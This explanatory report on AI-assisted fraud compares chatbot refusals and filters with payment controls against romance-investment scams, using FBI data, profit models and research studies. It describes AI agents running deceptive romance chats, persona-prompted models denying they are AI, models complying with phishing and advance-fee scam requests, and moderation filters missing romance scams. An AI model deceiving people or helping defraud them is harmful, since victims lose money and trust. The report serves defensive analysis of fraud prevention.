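# Stopping AI-enabled fraud: model refusals compared with controls on payments

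## How AI-assisted fraud works and where it can be stopped

In AI-assisted fraud, a criminal takes money by deception and uses an artificial intelligence system for part of the deceiving. The system may be a language model that writes and translates messages, or a tool that clones a voice, swaps a face in a video or forges an identity document. The criminal still has to collect the money and turn it into something spendable, so the fraud can be stopped either when the criminal uses the AI system or when the money moves.

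AI-assisted fraud can be stopped at the AI model or in the payment system of card networks, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. A model's developer can train it to refuse requests it classifies as harmful. Developers also filter what goes into and comes out of their models, monitor accounts and ban abusers. Together with refusals, these measures are called "model safeguards". A payment chokepoint is a payment service that many fraudsters depend on and few providers will supply, so losing it disrupts many scams at once.

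The romance-investment scam illustrates both places where fraud can be stopped, the AI model and the payment, because it runs for weeks and passes through many companies. The scammer builds a relationship online, then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminals call it "pig butchering"; researchers increasingly say "romance baiting". According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, more than any other kind of internet crime, and organised groups in Southeast Asia run much of it with forced labour. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best account of the work inside these groups, based on interviews with 145 insiders, most of them low-level scammers who had survived trafficking.

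### Finding a victim and winning trust

A worker first needs a false identity. Operators pay $70 to $100 for identity papers and use them to open social media or dating profiles. They have long used stolen photographs of real people for these profiles. Frontline's *Scammers Stole His Image To Lure the Lovesick* (2026) follows one man whose pictures scammers used in hundreds of fake profiles over more than eight years. Image generators now supply faces of people who don't exist, and the FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) also lists forged driver's licences and banking credentials among the images criminals generate. The fake trading site costs little even without AI. One trafficked worker told Gressel and colleagues that a replica with its source code sold for a little over $200. The image tool's developer, the social network and the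 firm hosting the site could each intervene at this point, though none of them has yet seen a theft.

Scammers contact large numbers of people and do much of their selection afterwards. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a compound in Myanmar, posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman and chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out show some 50,000 targets in a month, according to the Associated Press investigation *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026). Workers open with a "wrong number" text or a dating-app greeting, then ask about age, job, family and investment experience, and supervisors drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to answer. Language models can vary the opening messages, but fewer than 35% of the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI described this kind of automation.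 Phone carriers, dating sites and social networks have only a short time to act, because scammers soon move promising targets to an encrypted messaging app.

Weeks of conversation follow, and AI contributes most at this stage. In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily. They used it to make rough drafts sound as if an upper-class professional had written them, translate messages into languages they did not speak, and draft replies based on a victim's chat history.

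Some operations buy software that does this inside the chat window. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), a study by the Washington security nonprofit C4ADS, which worked with the AP, analyzed two such products. KT Smart Translation handles more than 100 languages and includes a role-play chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4, that a worker can load with a profession's vocabulary. SCRM Champion puts conversations from 15 platforms on one dashboard and writes automatic replies. The AP reported that scammers who bought such tools took in tens of millions of dollars.

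If a victim asks for a video call, workers use a face-swap program for a brief "verification" call or bring in a stand-in. AFP's *Fake Dubai prince scam* (2026) describes fraudsters who used real-time face-swapping to pose as Dubai's crown prince.

The AI company may be the only outside firm that can read a scammer's conversation with a victim and interrupt it, though it sees only the parts that pass through its model. The provider of an end-to-end encrypted messaging app cannot read the conversation. But a request to translate an affectionate good-morning message looks the same to the AI company whether it comes from a scammer or a husband. If the scammer uses a product like KT's, the AI company's direct customer is the software vendor, which makes the user harder to identify.

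Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could run part of the courtship alone. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a person trained for six hours on scam tactics. The other was an AI agent that added typing delays, small typos and check-ins after a silence. Participants trusted the agent more on a combined scale (p = 0.007). When each partner finally asked them to install a harmless app, 46% complied with the agent and 18% with the human.

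The gap is striking, but the sample was only 22 people, so it amounts to about ten against four. The agent recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, which may explain some of the gap. The researchers had also told participants to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, which a real scammer cannot do, and nobody lost money. On the other hand, the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. It seems safe to conclude that AI can sustain the middle stage of a romance scam, but the trial does not establish that it can find the victim or take the money.

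The insiders reported no scam that AI ran from end to end. They said this was mainly because trafficked labour still cost less than access to a model. Gressel and colleagues expect falling prices to change that. People may continue to run the last stage of a scam for longer, because syndicates give it to their most skilled staff, who have to notice a victim's hesitation and respond immediately.

### The payment

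The senior operator shows the victim a trading platform with invented profits and often allows a small withdrawal to make the site appear to work. The victim then deposits larger amounts, sometimes with borrowed money. When the victim tries to withdraw, the operator demands taxes and fees and then disappears. *'Fake love' crypto scammers ensnare US victims* (Chopra and Goldhamer, 2024) describes a Philadelphia technology worker who lost $450,000 this way, including her retirement savings, after months of messages and deepfake videos. AI can produce the videos and polish the instructions, but it cannot credit an account that no bank has opened or make a bank release money without the customer's approval or credentials. How much a payment company can do at this point depends on how the victim pays.

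When someone pays by card, the merchant sends the request to its acquiring bank, which provides the merchant's card-processing account and receives the card payments. The request then travels over a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it. The money follows later, usually within days. Card payments are easier to reverse than the other main kinds of payment. A cardholder who never received the goods, or never made the purchase, can dispute the charge, often for about four months. The issuing bank can then pull the money back from the acquiring bank, which recovers it from the merchant if it can. This process, called a chargeback, helps much less when the victim uses the card to buy cryptocurrency from an honest exchange, because the exchange delivered what it sold.

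In a bank transfer, the customer tells the bank to send money to another account. The sending bank debits the customer and the receiving bank credits the account holder, within seconds on an instant-payment system and typically the same day for a wire. There is no merchant involved and no chargeback. The sending bank can ask for the money back (a recall), but the receiving bank can return only what is left in the account and may want a legal guarantee first. The FBI therefore advises victims to contact their bank immediately. Acting quickly can help. In 2025, an FBI team froze 58% of the money in the cases it pursued.

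A crypto transfer needs no bank. The owner of the coins uses a secret key to sign an instruction moving them to another address. Computers on the network check the signature and add the transfer to a shared public ledger, the blockchain. Once the network has confirmed the transfer, nobody can cancel it, and only the recipient can send the coins back. In ABC News' *Americans lost $5.6 billion last year in cryptocurrency fraud scams* (2024), the FBI pointed to the speed and irreversibility of crypto transfers. Two kinds of company can freeze coins after they have moved. An exchange can block a balance in an account it manages, and the issuer of a stablecoin, a token pegged to a currency such as the dollar, can often disable tokens at a given address. Freezing stops the thief from spending the money but does not return it to the victim.

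Victims of investment fraud mostly pay in cryptocurrency, the hardest form of payment to reverse. ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals, reports from FBI data that 72% of investment-fraud incidents involved it. Few people keep their savings in cryptocurrency, so a typical victim sends money from a bank to a legitimate exchange, buys cryptocurrency there and forwards it to an address the scammer supplied. The bank and the exchange can each question the payment before the cryptocurrency leaves the exchange, but they can do very little afterwards.

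### Moving the money and cashing out

Scammers who steal money by bank transfer need an account to receive it, and they do not want to use their own. A money mule is a person whose bank account receives stolen money and passes it on. Only some mules know what they are doing. The FBI describes a Missouri homebuyer who wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account in March 2025 after receiving a false email from a "title company". The account's owner was another fraud victim, whom scammers had instructed to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. Romance scammers also need mule accounts.

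This kind of mule passes know-your-customer checks, the identity checks a financial firm must make before it opens an account, because the person and the papers are genuine. Criminals can also get past these checks by using AI to forge documents and generate faces for customers who do not exist. The bank that holds the account is the company best placed to act, because it can see large sums arrive from strangers and leave within hours.

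Scammers move cryptocurrency differently, passing it through a string of addresses that are visible on the public ledger but carry no names. To pay rent or buy property, someone usually has to convert the coins into ordinary money through a service called an off-ramp. Off-ramps include large exchanges and informal brokers who ask fewer questions. An exchange that checks identities can refuse the conversion or hold the coins for the police. But scammers can cover some business costs without converting their coins or using a bank. C4ADS found, for example, that KT took payment over Tron, a cryptocurrency network popular with Asian crime groups.

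Victims may lose more money to so-called recovery firms, which approach them and offer to retrieve what they lost for a fee. The FBI has warned of scammers who pose as its staff for this purpose and use AI-generated videos to support their story.

### Who makes the payment, and which tool deceives

In the romance scam, the victim makes every payment. Tricking someone into sending money by bank transfer is called authorised push payment fraud. In account takeover, by contrast, the criminal obtains a password or security code, logs in to the account and sends the money. The FBI counted about 4,700 complaints of takeover by criminals posing as bank support staff in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, and notes that one incident can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts.

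Stronger login checks can keep an intruder out, but they do not stop a customer who has been deceived into sending money, because that person is the real account holder. US federal law generally requires a bank to refund a consumer for an electronic transfer that an outsider made without permission, if the consumer reports it in time. This protection does not normally cover a transfer that the consumer was deceived into sending.

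Criminals use AI tools both to trick victims into authorising payments and to break into their bank accounts. According to the FBI, they use cloned voices for both, imitating a relative in trouble in the first case and the account owner in the second. A text model receives requests in words, which sometimes reveal their purpose, and its developer can train it to refuse. A voice cloner may receive only a recording and a sentence to read aloud, and a face-swap program only a photograph and a camera feed. These tools usually come from other developers, and some run entirely on the user's own computer, so a chatbot's refusal has no effect on them.

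### How much fraud involves AI

The public reported $20.877 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, according to the FBI's annual report. Of just over a million complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI, and these accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the reported losses. Investment fraud made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payment, was second at $30 million.

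These figures are less precise than they look. The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" when it contains a reference to AI, so the label depends largely on what the victim noticed and wrote down. The breakdown by type of crime adds up to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, and there is no explanation beside it for the shortfall from the totals. The FBI's table for people over 60 marks the label as not recorded in 2023 or 2024, so there is no earlier series for comparison.

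Complaint data very likely undercount the use of AI in fraud. Victims cannot report AI translation they didn't notice, and nearly all the volunteers in the WhatsApp trial who briefly suspected their partner was an AI dismissed the suspicion. Investment losses reported as involving AI came to $632 million, out of more than $8 billion in total, and the FBI argues that this gap shows many victims miss the AI. The gap alone is weak evidence, because it would also appear if most scammers used no AI. The insider interviews are better evidence. If every worker asked was using ChatGPT daily, the 6% of investment complaints labelled as involving AI is probably far too low. Many victims also never complain. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, estimates that fraud cost Americans nearly $200 billion in 2024, according to the AP, while IC3 recorded $16.6 billion that year.

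Some errors may also inflate the count of AI-enabled fraud. A complaint about a fake "AI trading bot" fits the FBI's definition even if the scammer wrote the pitch without AI.

Even a perfect count would not show how much of the loss AI caused. The $893 million is everything those victims lost, including what they would have lost to scammers without AI. AI's contribution is the difference between actual losses and what the same gangs would have taken without it, which nobody has measured. Investment complaints that mention AI report average losses of about $145,000, against $118,500 for all investment complaints, but this may be because people who lose more write longer, more detailed reports, which are more likely to mention AI. Reported investment losses rose from $4.6 billion in 2023 to $8.6 billion in 2025, as language models spread through the scam compounds. But the number of investment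 complaints also nearly doubled, and the FBI's data cannot separate the effect of better tools from that of more scammers or more willingness to report.

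## How to compare the cost that different defences impose on fraudsters

A method from a study of email spam can be used to compare how much a fraud operation suffers from losing an AI model with how much it suffers from losing a way to collect money, which complaint totals cannot show. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the businesses behind spam for medicines, replica watches and pirated software, and asked which of their suppliers would be hardest to replace. They proposed judging a defence by what it costs the defender and how much it damages the criminal's business. The damage is the sum of the replacement cost, which is the money and time the criminal spends replacing what the defender removed, and the revenue lost in the meantime.

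The researchers could not quantify all of this exactly, but some of the differences were obvious. Spammers could buy domain names in bulk for under $1 each, and access to a thousand hijacked computers in Western countries for about $200. A card-processing account was much harder to get. Applying directly to an acquiring bank took days or weeks, and the researchers found no middleman who would supply a working account in under five days. Few banks knowingly accepted such customers, and three of them handled more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

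Fraudsters can lose far more money while waiting for a replacement than they pay for it. The blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis found that crypto scams with traceable payments to AI vendors had median revenue of $4,838 a day (Burns Koven, 2026, *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*). An operation of that size would lose about $24,000 if it could not collect money for five days, but about $200 if it lost a website and had another running within an hour. Losing access to an AI model would cut only the revenue that depended on it, because staff can write their own messages and victims who are already persuaded can still pay.

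The ranking of defences can change when the burden on the defender is included. Suspending spammers' domain names required cooperation from registrars around the world, which Levchenko and colleagues describe as slow and fraught with politics. A bank that questions large transfers delays honest customers, and a fair comparison has to count that delay as well as the bank's own expenses.

### Profit per person approached

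Replacement cost works well for a single event, such as the closure of an account. Refusals and payment checks operate all the time, so it is easier to see their effect in the scammer's average profit from each person approached:

profit = p × s × V × (1 − f) − c

Here p is the chance of deceiving the person, s is the chance that the payment then gets through, V is the sum paid, f is the share that launderers keep, and c is the cost of approaching the person. Refusals mainly raise c, because the scammer has to reword the request, find another model or pay a person to do the work. Payment controls lower s, and they also raise f if launderers charge more for riskier work.

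This example sets V at $2,764, Chainalysis's average scam payment for 2025. The average was $782 a year earlier, according to Investment Executive's *Hey Grok, supercharge my crypto scam!* (2026). The other numbers are illustrative. Suppose the scammer deceives one person in a thousand (p = 0.1%), 80% of payments get through, launderers keep 20% and each approach costs ten cents. Expected revenue is then $1.77 per approach, and profit is about $1.67.

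| Change to the example | Profit per approach | Fall in profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.67 | – |
| Cost per approach doubles to $0.20 | $1.57 | 6% |
| Launderers' share doubles to 40% | $1.23 | 26% |
| Half as many payments get through | $0.78 | 53% |
| Human labour replaces AI, at $1.50 per approach | $0.27 | 84% |
| Human labour, and half as many payments get through | −$0.62 | More than 100% |

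Doubling c has little effect on profit because c is small relative to revenue. Returning to human labour would raise c many times over, so a refusal that forced scammers to do so would cut profit by more than blocking half the payments. The value of a refusal therefore depends on whether another model is available. Suppose some refused scammers find a substitute that doubles c and the rest go back to human labour. About 60% would have to go back to human labour for refusals to cut average profit as much as blocking half the payments.

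A refusal seems unlikely to add much to a fraudster's costs, because the fraudster can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open-weight models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the leading models. The comparison uses general benchmarks, which do not measure skill at deception, but writing affectionate messages probably does not require the newest model. A refusal could also lower p, the fraudster's chance of success, if the substitute is less persuasive. In the WhatsApp trial, for instance, more people complied with the AI agent than with the human.

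The last row of the table suggests that the two defences work better together. If an approach using AI costs ten cents, banks would have to stop more than 95% of payments to make the scam unprofitable. At $1.50 an approach, stopping about a third would be enough.

These results are sensitive to the size of the theft. The $2,764 is an average per payment, and a romance-scam victim may make many payments. If V is instead $118,500, the average loss in the FBI's investment complaints, and nothing else changes, returning to human labour cuts profit by only 2%. But such a large scam presumably succeeds less often. If one person in 100,000 falls for it, the fraudster makes about 66 cents per approach with AI and loses money with human labour.

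### Why costly conversation limits scams

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, worked out how the rarity of victims limits a scam. He treats each person a scammer engages as an investment that may fail. Let d be the share of people who would eventually pay, G the net gain from each of them and C the cost of a failed attempt. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

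d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people would pay, a scammer profits only when the gain from a success is more than 99 times the cost of a failure. This restates the break-even point of the profit formula. In the worked example, a scammer who spends ten cents per approach breaks even by deceiving one person in about 17,700, while one who spends $1.50 has to deceive one in about 1,180.

Scammers can improve on this by choosing whom to pursue, but they choose imperfectly. Herley gives the example of a scammer who, shown one potential victim and one other person, picks the potential victim 90% of the time. A success brings in nine times the cost of a failure. If one person in ten is a potential victim, the most profitable strategy is to pursue about 82% of the potential victims and 18% of everyone else. If only one in a hundred is, the scammer should pursue 34% of the potential victims and 1.3% of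 everyone else, because pursuing more people would add too many costly failures. So when potential victims become ten times rarer, the number of people robbed falls 24-fold.

Herley uses this to explain the "Nigerian prince" email. Sending the first message costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a correspondence that takes up the scammer's time. A story that most people recognise as a scam discourages sceptics from replying, so the scammer spends that time on the people most likely to pay.

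Radu Umbres, in Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. The Nigerian story may be what poor newcomers can afford, while better-funded scammers earn more with other stories. This is a good objection to Herley's account of the emails, but his arithmetic does not depend on that account. Supervisors in the Myanmar compounds told staff to drop targets who seemed poor or sceptical, which is more direct evidence that scammers try to limit the time they spend on conversation.

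This limit loosens when conversations cost scammers less. In Herley's example, one person in a hundred is a potential victim. If a failed attempt cost a tenth as much, then by his formula the scammer should pursue about 80% of potential victims instead of 34%, and about 17% of everyone else instead of 1.3%. Scammers would have less reason to put off sceptics with an absurd story, and they could use AI to profitably pursue many people who were not worth a human scammer's time.

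Cheaper attempts would also help beginners keep going through a run of failures. Herley describes an attacker who starts with $10,000, spends $20 per attempt and succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. The money runs out after 500 attempts, and there is about a 60% chance that none of them succeeds. At ten cents per attempt, the same budget would pay for 100,000 attempts.

Conversation still costs scammers money. People still run the last stage of romance scams, and compound insiders said trafficked labour was cheaper than AI. Payment controls also matter in Herley's account, because he counts a victim as a failure if the scammer cannot extract their money. Blocking a payment makes profitable victims rarer, and it does so after the scammer has already paid for the conversation.

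Chainalysis's data fit the idea that AI lets scammers handle more people. Burns Koven reports that scams with visible payments to AI vendors received an average of 35.1 transfers a day, against 3.89 for other scams. Their median daily revenue was also about nine times higher ($4,838 against $518), so most of the difference in revenue seems to come from more payments rather than larger ones. But this does not show that AI caused the difference. Larger and better-organised groups may be more likely to buy AI tools. Chainalysis also counts a scam as AI-linked only if it can see the purchase on a blockchain, so a group that pays for a chatbot with a credit card is counted among the other scams.

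### Falling AI prices

The price of AI is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's research on the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That price fell about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, a five- to tenfold fall per year. Neither estimate measures the price of a persuasive conversation, and Roodman and Bye found that the price of any given performance level falls more slowly over time.

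In the worked example, cheaper AI adds little to the scammer's profit. If AI were the whole cost of an approach, a 13-fold fall in its price would take c from ten cents to less than one cent and raise profit by under 6%. Most of the saving came earlier, when AI at ten cents an approach replaced a person at $1.50. But c also includes phone numbers, social media profiles and staff, and there is no reason to expect their prices to fall as fast.

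Falling prices have a larger effect on how long a refusal keeps reducing a scammer's profit. Suppose a refused scammer has to switch to a model that costs ten times as much, or $1 per approach instead of 10 cents. Profit falls by 54%, about as much as if banks had blocked half the payments. If the price of the substitute then falls 13-fold in a year, it costs less than eight cents per approach, and the scammer no longer loses any profit by having switched. If the price falls fivefold a year, it takes about 17 months to return to 10 cents.

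Getting a bank to handle a payment does not become cheaper for fraudsters in the same way. But AI affects payment controls too. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that AI is also making it cheaper to get fake customers through identity checks.

### Wasting a scammer's AI budget

If failed conversations limit scams, defenders could try to create more of these conversations. Herley suggested planting false targets who look promising but never pay. Volunteers known as scam-baiters were already doing this by hand, mostly for fun.

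*Your Token Is Gone* (Xing, Wang and Yu, 2026) proposes an automated version for scams run by AI. Its system, TokenTrap, sends a suspected scam bot harmless requests that take a lot of computing, such as a mathematical task that the bot must keep checking and rewriting. This is meant to run up the scammer's bill for tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process and providers charge for. Over 50 rounds, the tasks used 568 to 2,487 times as many tokens as a single ordinary reply.

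Those multiples are large mainly because they compare 50 rounds with one reply. When the researchers just asked the model to continue for 50 rounds, it used about 1.3 million tokens. TokenTrap's special tasks used roughly the same number in one of the three set-ups and fewer in the other two. The researchers also ran the tests on a small model, in systems they had built themselves. One system had a checker that never accepted the work. With a cooperative checker, that system finished in one round and used 99% fewer tokens. A real scammer would choose the checker and could also limit the length of each conversation.

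Xing and colleagues did not measure how much money scammers lost or show that fewer scams succeeded. At an illustrative price of ten cents per million tokens, even their longest conversation would cost a scammer about 13 cents. Decoys probably cost scammers more when they take up a human's time, which is still the expensive part of running a scam.

### Fraud that returns, and what the formula leaves out

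Blocked fraud may come back through another method, channel, target or place, which criminologists call displacement. The net benefit of a defence, before subtracting its costs, is

net benefit = fraud blocked × (1 − share that returns)

If a defence blocks $10 million of fraud but 70% of it moves elsewhere, the defence prevents $3 million. A defence that blocks $5 million prevents $4 million if 20% moves elsewhere. The share that moves can be high. Huione, a guarantee marketplace, held payments in escrow between criminals and their suppliers. Burns Koven says that after Telegram removed some of Huione's accounts, its vendors carried on largely uninterrupted on other platforms.

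A defence can damage a criminal's business without benefiting the public. An operation might lose $24,000 while it replaces a payment account, then defraud the same people it would have defrauded anyway. The public benefits if the delay saves some victims or if the expense makes some scams not worth running.

The profit formula also leaves out how many people a scammer approaches. An operation that loses half its profit per approach can make the same total by approaching twice as many people, unless it runs short of staff, phone numbers or targets. AI eases staff shortages. The terms are also not independent of one another. A bank's warning can lower p by alerting the victim, and a limit on large transfers can lead the scammer to ask for several small ones.

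This comparison also leaves out fixed costs and new entrants. Someone starting a scam has to obtain software, accounts and a launderer before approaching anyone, and a small profit per approach may never cover those costs. A refusal that barely inconveniences an established gang could still deter a beginner who does not know how to run another model. But if AI makes starting a scam cheap enough, newcomers may replace the operations that a payment control drives out.

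Fraudsters' profit is a poor measure of the harm to workers in scam compounds. If refusals made AI more expensive but fraud stayed profitable, the compounds would have more reason to use trafficked labour.

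## How well model refusals hold back fraud requests

A refusal can make fraud harder only if the model treats the request as harmful. Models do this fairly reliably when a user asks for help with a crime, but much less reliably when a user asks for a friendly message that is part of one.

### How refusals and filters work

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. The developer then trains it on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. Later, people or another AI model score its answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards answers that score well. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), describes the traditional goal as training a model either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's intent. The researchers consider this approach strong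 against openly malicious requests but brittle when the intent is hidden.

After this training, the model tends to refuse whatever resembles the harmful examples, rather than checking requests against a forbidden list. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in 2,390 requests from a cybersecurity competition. They converted each request into numbers that represent its meaning and trained a classifier to predict refusals from them. It scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only the presence of alarming words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.57. Closeness in meaning therefore seems to matter more than any particular word, though the researchers could not say exactly what the boundary between refused and answered requests represents.

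Filters are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check what the user sends or what the model writes. A developer can adjust a filter without retraining the main model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a system that passes a request to Opus 5, a model with less ability in biology, when a filter detects a restricted biology task. But passing a romance scammer's request to a weaker model would achieve little, because writing affectionate messages does not require a strong model.

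Much of the text used in fraud, from good-morning messages to marketing emails, looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know its purpose. Heiding and Lermen (2025) point out in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* that a malicious message and a legitimate one can be identical. OpenAI's newer training method judges the safety of the model's answer instead of sorting requests into two groups. That should help with requests about malware or explosives, where a useful answer can leave out the dangerous details, but not with requests for affectionate messages, which contain no such details.

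### Requests for criminal know-how

In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute tested how much a fraudster could learn from a chatbot. The researchers wrote requests for romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft. Each script followed the crime through six stages: planning, researching the target, falsifying identities or documents, engaging with the victim, evading detection, and scaling up. The researchers asked two questions at each stage, the second to get more detail. They varied the criminal between an amateur, a lone technician and an organised group. Law enforcement and policy experts checked the scenarios. The team ran 1,674 of these 12-question conversations on 14 models, a total of 20,088 evaluations, and repeated each one five times.

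GPT-4.1 graded how ready each answer was to use in a fraud, on an "actionability" scale from 1 to 6. A refusal scored 1, generic information 2, and a draft that needed more work 3. Material ready for immediate use scored 4, and tools that could carry out tasks themselves scored 5 or 6. Of all the answers, 88.5% scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or more. GPT-4.1's scores matched those of human experts somewhat less closely than the experts' scores matched one another.

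A second scale measured how far an answer went beyond what a web search would provide. On this scale, 67.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, 25% scored 3, and 7.5% scored 4 or more. A score of 3 meant that the model organised information more efficiently than a person doing the research by hand. So the models supplied background more often than finished material.

Two of the 14 models were uncensored versions of open-weight models, altered so that they rarely refuse. They gave ready-to-use answers 22.5% of the time. One of them, asked to invent backstories for dating profiles, advised the user to be honest but still supplied usable material. Both were fairly small, so the comparison may understate what a leading model would provide without its safeguards.

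The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary for general readers, attributes the ready-to-use answers almost entirely to open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. The paper's figures do not seem to support this. The uncensored models account for two of the 30 model configurations listed, so at a rate of 22.5% they would have produced only about a quarter of the ready-to-use answers. The other 12 models must have produced the rest, at a rate of roughly 4%. The fivefold difference is good evidence that safeguards reduce this kind of help, but it does not mean that a fraudster needs an uncensored model to get any.

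The choice of model affected the scores more than the type of fraud or the criminal's skill, and larger or newer models did not consistently help more. Requests with no stated criminal purpose got more help, although few of the answers were ready to use. When the purpose was openly criminal, models were still stricter about technical crime than about social manipulation. Requests about identity theft averaged 1.17 for actionability, close to complete refusal, compared with 1.46 for romance scams and 1.62 for executive impersonation. The same model could also respond differently to the same question. A reasoning model refused in one run because the conversation as a whole suggested malicious intent, but supplied the technical details with a warning in another.

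These results probably understate what a determined criminal could obtain. Mai and colleagues used only simple ways of getting help from the models, tested models from 2025 or earlier, and left out images, audio and video. They also had experts judge what a web search would find instead of having people search, and those judgements could be wrong in either direction.

The study also measures help that established scam groups may not need. A trafficked worker at a scam compound in Myanmar told Gressel and colleagues that the compound supplied scripted dialogues to copy and paste, and trained staff to give targets "emotional value". Such a group loses little if a chatbot refuses to explain how a romance scam works, while a beginner with no playbook or experienced boss loses more.

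### Friendly messages and ordinary filters

Refusals do not appear to hinder the polishing, translating and drafting that compound workers do with ChatGPT every day. Gressel and colleagues report that managers told staff to avoid Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government. This suggests that the managers worried more about surveillance than about refusals.

The seven-day WhatsApp trial is more direct evidence, because its AI agent ran on ordinary commercial models, and their safeguards did not stop it from keeping up a deceptive friendship for a week. The agent outdid the human operators, and participants sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages. Experienced scammers might have done better than the trial's newly trained operators, but the volunteers came mostly from a university community and were probably harder to fool than typical victims.

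Those safeguards are supposed to include honesty about being an AI. Gressel and colleagues gave the agent's persona to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked each one five direct questions, 20 times per question. All three models denied being an AI every time.

The researchers then tested whether commercial filters would catch a romance scam in progress. They used GPT-4.1 to generate 250 seven-day conversations covering first contact and trust-building, and three experts on these scams reviewed 40% of them for realism. For comparison, they generated the same number of tax scams, e-commerce scams and ordinary chats. They counted a conversation as flagged if a filter flagged any of its messages.

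| Conversations flagged | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance scams | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers read the flagged romance messages and found that every flag was a mistake, such as playful teasing classified as harassment, so the 18.8% is not even a partial success. Each conversation ran to at least 210 messages, so a filter that wrongly flags one message in a thousand would flag about the same share of conversations.

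OpenAI's and Google's tools failed to detect any kind of scam, which is unsurprising because they look mainly for abusive language. Llama Guard caught nearly all the tax scams, which rely on threats and urgent demands for money, but none of the romance scams, which contain neither at this stage. The experiment used artificial conversations and filters that companies sell or give to other developers, so it does not show what OpenAI or Anthropic could detect by monitoring accounts on their own services.

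Gressel and colleagues suggest looking for patterns across a whole conversation, such as rapid intimacy followed by a turn to finance. *HRGuard* (2026), a study of AI agents that help a user manipulate a third person, also favours judging the whole exchange over individual replies. This should work better if one model handles the entire scam. But in the compounds, senior staff take over when the subject turns to investment. If they use a different chatbot account or none at all, the AI company may never see the part about money.

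### Phishing emails sent to older people

A phishing email, which tries to trick the reader into clicking a link or giving up information, is much shorter than a romance scam and easier to test. Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked a link, and 12 of the emails (about 4.5%) got a click.

The trial shows that AI-written phishing can deceive some older people, but it had no group that received human-written emails, so it cannot show that AI made the emails more effective. A click also does much less harm than a payment. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful. One who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money to a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

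The researchers also tested whether six leading models of 2025 would write fraudulent emails. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 complied least. Each of the other four complied with at least 70% of requests of one or more types. Some models wrote the email even when the request openly stated its criminal purpose.

### Results for 2026 models

More recent models still differ widely. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested ten of them on a common marketplace scam in which a seller offers free furniture, collects a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire, a researcher at the security company F-Secure, gave each model short instructions for playing the seller. A second copy of the model played the buyer, with one of four personalities from credulous to guarded. Each model had 120 conversations, and 737 of the 1,200 (61%) ended with the buyer sending money in advance.

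| Seller model (120 conversations each) | Refused or warned the buyer | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer paid in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 88 | 25 |
| Muse Spark Open | 55 | 1 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 41 | 78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 29 | 90 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 4 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 2 | 104 |

In the remaining conversations, the buyer walked away or the two sides reached no agreement. The other three models in the test (GLM, Nemotron and Qwen) never refused, and each collected money in 89 to 102 conversations.

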